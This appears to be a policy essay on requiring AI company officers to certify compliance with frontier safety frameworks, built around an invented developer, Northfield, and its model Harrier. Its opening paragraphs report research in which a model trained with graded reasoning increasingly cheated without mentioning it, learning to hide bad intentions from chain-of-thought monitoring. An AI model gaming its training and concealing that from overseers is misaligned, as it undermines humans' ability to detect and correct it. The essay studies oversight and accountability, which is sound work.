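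An officer can attest to the existence of such a fault more easily than to its effects. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes Google's analysis of a small training run, not used for any product, in which the scoring could penalise what the model wrote in its reasoning. The share of its cheating that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end. The result shows that the danger is real, but not how far it applied to Anthropic's models, which were trained on different tasks with different scoring.

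OpenAI found a similar fault when it scanned its past training runs, and concluded that the fault was unlikely to have done much damage. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed. The reviewer wrote that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern, but saw perhaps a 3 percent chance that the models had learned to stop mentioning bad intentions. The reviewer thought the evidence looked reasonable to a reader who trusted OpenAI, but "absolutely not convincing" to one who suspected it of selecting its evidence. An officer's signature would have shown that someone at OpenAI vouched for the conclusion, but a suspicious reader would still have needed the missing data.

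### Certifying 38 of 40 requirements

Suppose that California amended SB 53 to require an officer's certificate, under penalty of perjury, after each release. Northfield's frontier AI framework contains 40 requirements. When it releases a model called Harrier on 4 May, it has evidence that it met 38 of them. Under requirement 17, outside testers had to attack Harrier's cybersecurity filter before release, but they did so a week afterwards. Nobody checked that scoring software could not read the model's reasoning, which requirement 31 called for. Adler knows this from an index of evidence her staff prepared.

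An unqualified certificate would take one sentence:

> Northfield AI complied with its frontier AI framework when it released Harrier on 4 May.

Adler can't sign this because she knows it is false. Her lawyers might suggest adding "in all material respects". That phrase might cover the late test if the filter held up, but it would be hard to call a missing check on the model's training immaterial without knowing what the check would have found. The Attorney General also couldn't tell from the phrase that Northfield had weighed two failures and decided neither mattered.

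A certificate with exceptions would be longer:

> Northfield AI met 38 of the 40 requirements in its framework before it released Harrier on 4 May. I attach an index of the evidence. We met requirement 17 late. Outside testers attacked the filter from 11 to 16 May and got past it in 2 of 300 attempts, and we fixed both weaknesses on 20 May. We have not met requirement 31, because nobody checked whether scoring software could read the model's reasoning. Staff will finish the check by 30 June. I read the index, opened the records for 12 of the 38 requirements, and asked the heads of testing and training whether they knew of other exceptions. They said no.

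The Attorney General now knows that Adler opened only 12 records, so an investigator might start with the other 26. The count of 38 could mislead a hurried reader, because requirement 31 may matter more than a dozen of the others combined.

An acknowledgement of non-compliance, like the one that New York accepts for cybersecurity, would begin with the failures:

> Northfield AI did not comply with its frontier AI framework when it released Harrier on 4 May. It met requirement 17 late and has not met requirement 31.

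It would then give the same dates, results and plan for the missing check. But Adler would not vouch for the other 38 requirements.

| Document | What the regulator learns | What Adler risks | What Northfield risks under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unqualified certificate | Nothing about either failure | A perjury charge, because she knows about both | Up to $3 million, if the state finds out |
| Certificate with exceptions | Both failures, and where to find evidence for the rest | A perjury charge only if she knows that part of it is false | Up to $2 million, on its own admission |
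| Acknowledgement | Both failures, but little about the other 38 requirements | A perjury charge only if she knowingly misdescribes the failures | Up to $2 million, on its own admission |

The certificate with exceptions is the most useful of these to a regulator because it covers all 40 requirements. The acknowledgement suits a company with so many failures that a list of exceptions would be misleading.

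The penalties in the last column give Northfield little financial reason to be honest. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. Northfield would risk up to $2 million by admitting its two violations, and up to $3 million if it lied and was caught, because the false filing would be a third violation. If the state always sought the maximum, a company that cared only about money would do better to lie unless it thought the chance of discovery was above two in three. If the state sought half as much after an admission, that threshold would fall to one in three. A personal penalty works differently because Adler could go to jail for a lie that saved the company money.

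### The case for a signature

Much of the benefit would come before anyone signed, when the officer asked her staff for evidence. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) draws on his experience running a hair-supplement company to argue that personal liability makes leaders ensure that problems reach them early, before managers can downplay them. Tsetis now invests in AI companies, including Anthropic and xAI, so his proposal would burden businesses he partly owns.

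Anthropic's failure to keep its model's reasoning away from the scoring software in some training tasks suggests how certification could help. Redwood Research speculated that many teams had built the tasks separately and that nobody was responsible for preventing this error in all of them. An officer who had to certify that point would have asked who had checked it. Redwood Research estimated that a fairly reliable check would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up, so the officer could reasonably have asked for one before signing.

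But a certificate leads people to ask mainly about what it covers. Tsetis replies that personal exposure makes leaders worry about risks that aren't on any checklist. That may have been true of him, but companies in New York filed false cybersecurity certifications for years, even though the regulation listed the protections they lacked.

A signature also makes it easier to prove what an executive knew. *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026) objects that AI companies report on their own safety without personal liability for misrepresentation. Tsetis wants consequences for leaders who ignore their safety teams' warnings or hide problems from the public. In either case, a prosecutor would need evidence of what the leader knew and when. Adler's certificate would show that she had read the index and questioned two department heads by a certain date. An executive might respond by reading less, but she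 would have to describe her limited checks in the certificate or lie about them.

Other proposals from 2026 would punish executives or companies for what their models do. Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) called for prosecutors to charge chief executives whose products break the law. Baker (2026), in *Like drunk drivers, AI CEOs should be criminally liable*, doubted that the current federal government would regulate AI well and preferred criminal liability. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

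These proposals address a different problem from false statements. Adler could sign an accurate certificate for a model that later broke into a government website. Ines Duarte, the invented officer who certified compliance despite a skipped test, lied about a model that harmed nobody, so a law that punished only harm would not apply to her.

Employees would gain a specific statement they could contradict. If Adler certified that Northfield had met all 40 requirements, an engineer who knew that nobody had done the check in requirement 31 could disprove it with that one fact. It would be harder to disprove a statement that the company considered the risk very low. The final text of SB 1047 extended whistleblower protection to contractors, unpaid safety advisers and corporate officers, so it would also have protected an officer who refused to sign and told the Attorney General why. But the bill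 didn't require developers to show the statement to their staff, who can't correct it if they haven't seen it. Lawmakers could solve this by requiring developers to circulate it internally.

### The case against

The Trump administration called attestation a paperwork exercise when it dropped the federal software form, and an AI developer could make the same complaint. The extra work a certificate would create depends on the records the company already has. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that AI companies already have internal safety systems but lack independent standard-setting and auditing. If he is right, most of the evidence in Northfield's index would already exist, and compiling it would not take much work. A company with poor records would have the most work to do, and it is also the company that regulators have most reason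 to question.

Vague wording is a more serious problem. Andreessen Horowitz predicted in 2024 that lawyers would fill officers' filings with every conceivable risk. A developer can also protect its officer by writing a vaguer framework. Adler could certify that Northfield "took appropriate steps to assess cyberattack risk", whatever the steps were. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* warns that companies may interpret their own frameworks loosely to get around safety requirements.

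The framework at issue in the Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI was fairly specific. After testing its GPT-5.3-Codex model, OpenAI rated the model's cybersecurity risk as "high". Control Plane Labs, a critical blog, wrote that this rating triggered a requirement for safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour that the developer did not intend. If an officer had had to certify compliance under threat of prosecution, OpenAI's lawyers would probably have wanted to clarify that requirement before the release, perhaps by weakening it.

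A certificate can't stop a company from setting itself easy requirements, because it only covers whether the company has kept its own promises. ARI (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes federal minimum standards for what a framework must contain, with independent checks on compliance. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that under the FRONTIER Act, only very large developers would face an outside judgement of whether their practices are adequate. Other large developers could still set themselves easy requirements.

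The threat of prosecution might also make internal records less candid, because some engineers would record fewer doubts if they thought their notes could help convict their boss. Anthropic admitted that its errors reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models". A defence lawyer would probably have cut that sentence from a filing made under penalty of perjury. Redwood Research criticised the errors but thanked Anthropic for reporting them and encouraged it to continue.

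Lawmakers could reduce this risk by specifying which records a company must keep, as SB 1047 did for safety tests, though this would work better for test results than for an engineer's private worries. The risk is also a reason to limit criminal liability to knowing lies, since staff would have less cause to fear that an honest note about an uncertain result could send someone to jail.

The remaining objection is that a signature puts the blame on one person for the work of hundreds. If Redwood Research's guess about Anthropic's training teams is right, no individual caused the fault there. Tsetis partly agrees. He writes that nobody can guarantee that an AI system is safe, and he would not punish executives for every failure. A process attestation keeps the burden fairly narrow, because Adler would answer only for what she said about the 40 requirements, not for every mistake behind them.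 Making her vouch that Harrier will never cause a catastrophe would be much less fair.

The signer may also be the wrong person. If Northfield's chief executive set the release date and Adler had asked for another week to finish the outside tests, Adler's signature would draw attention away from the chief executive's decision. New York's cybersecurity rule partly avoids this by requiring both the top executive and the security chief to sign. A certificate could also name whoever approved the release despite the missing evidence.

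### Proposals to check the claims instead

Several proposals from 2026 rely more on checking developers' claims than on punishing the people who make them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) supports having companies design and disclose their safety practices and government bodies verify what they claim. Senators were considering whether to let the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Anthropic asked Congress in June to require independent safety testing of the most powerful models and to let the government block dangerous releases (Quartz, 2026).

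Outside review can uncover honest mistakes, which perjury law doesn't punish and a signature may never reveal. When Redwood Research reviewed a draft of OpenAI's analysis, it found that crucial information was missing, and OpenAI added answers to the most important questions. But Redwood Research still had to trust OpenAI on some points, partly because the scale of OpenAI's training was commercially sensitive. A named officer's signature would be most useful for claims like these, which outsiders can't check but someone inside the company knows to be true or false.

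State laws differ in how much outside checking would support a signature. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, California lawmakers added a requirement for outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it, so developers only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. New York's final law took the same approach, while Illinois made outside audits mandatory. If all three states required Adler's certificate, an auditor in Illinois would probably notice that there was no evidence for requirement 31. California and New York might learn of the missing check only if Adler listed it or an employee reported it.
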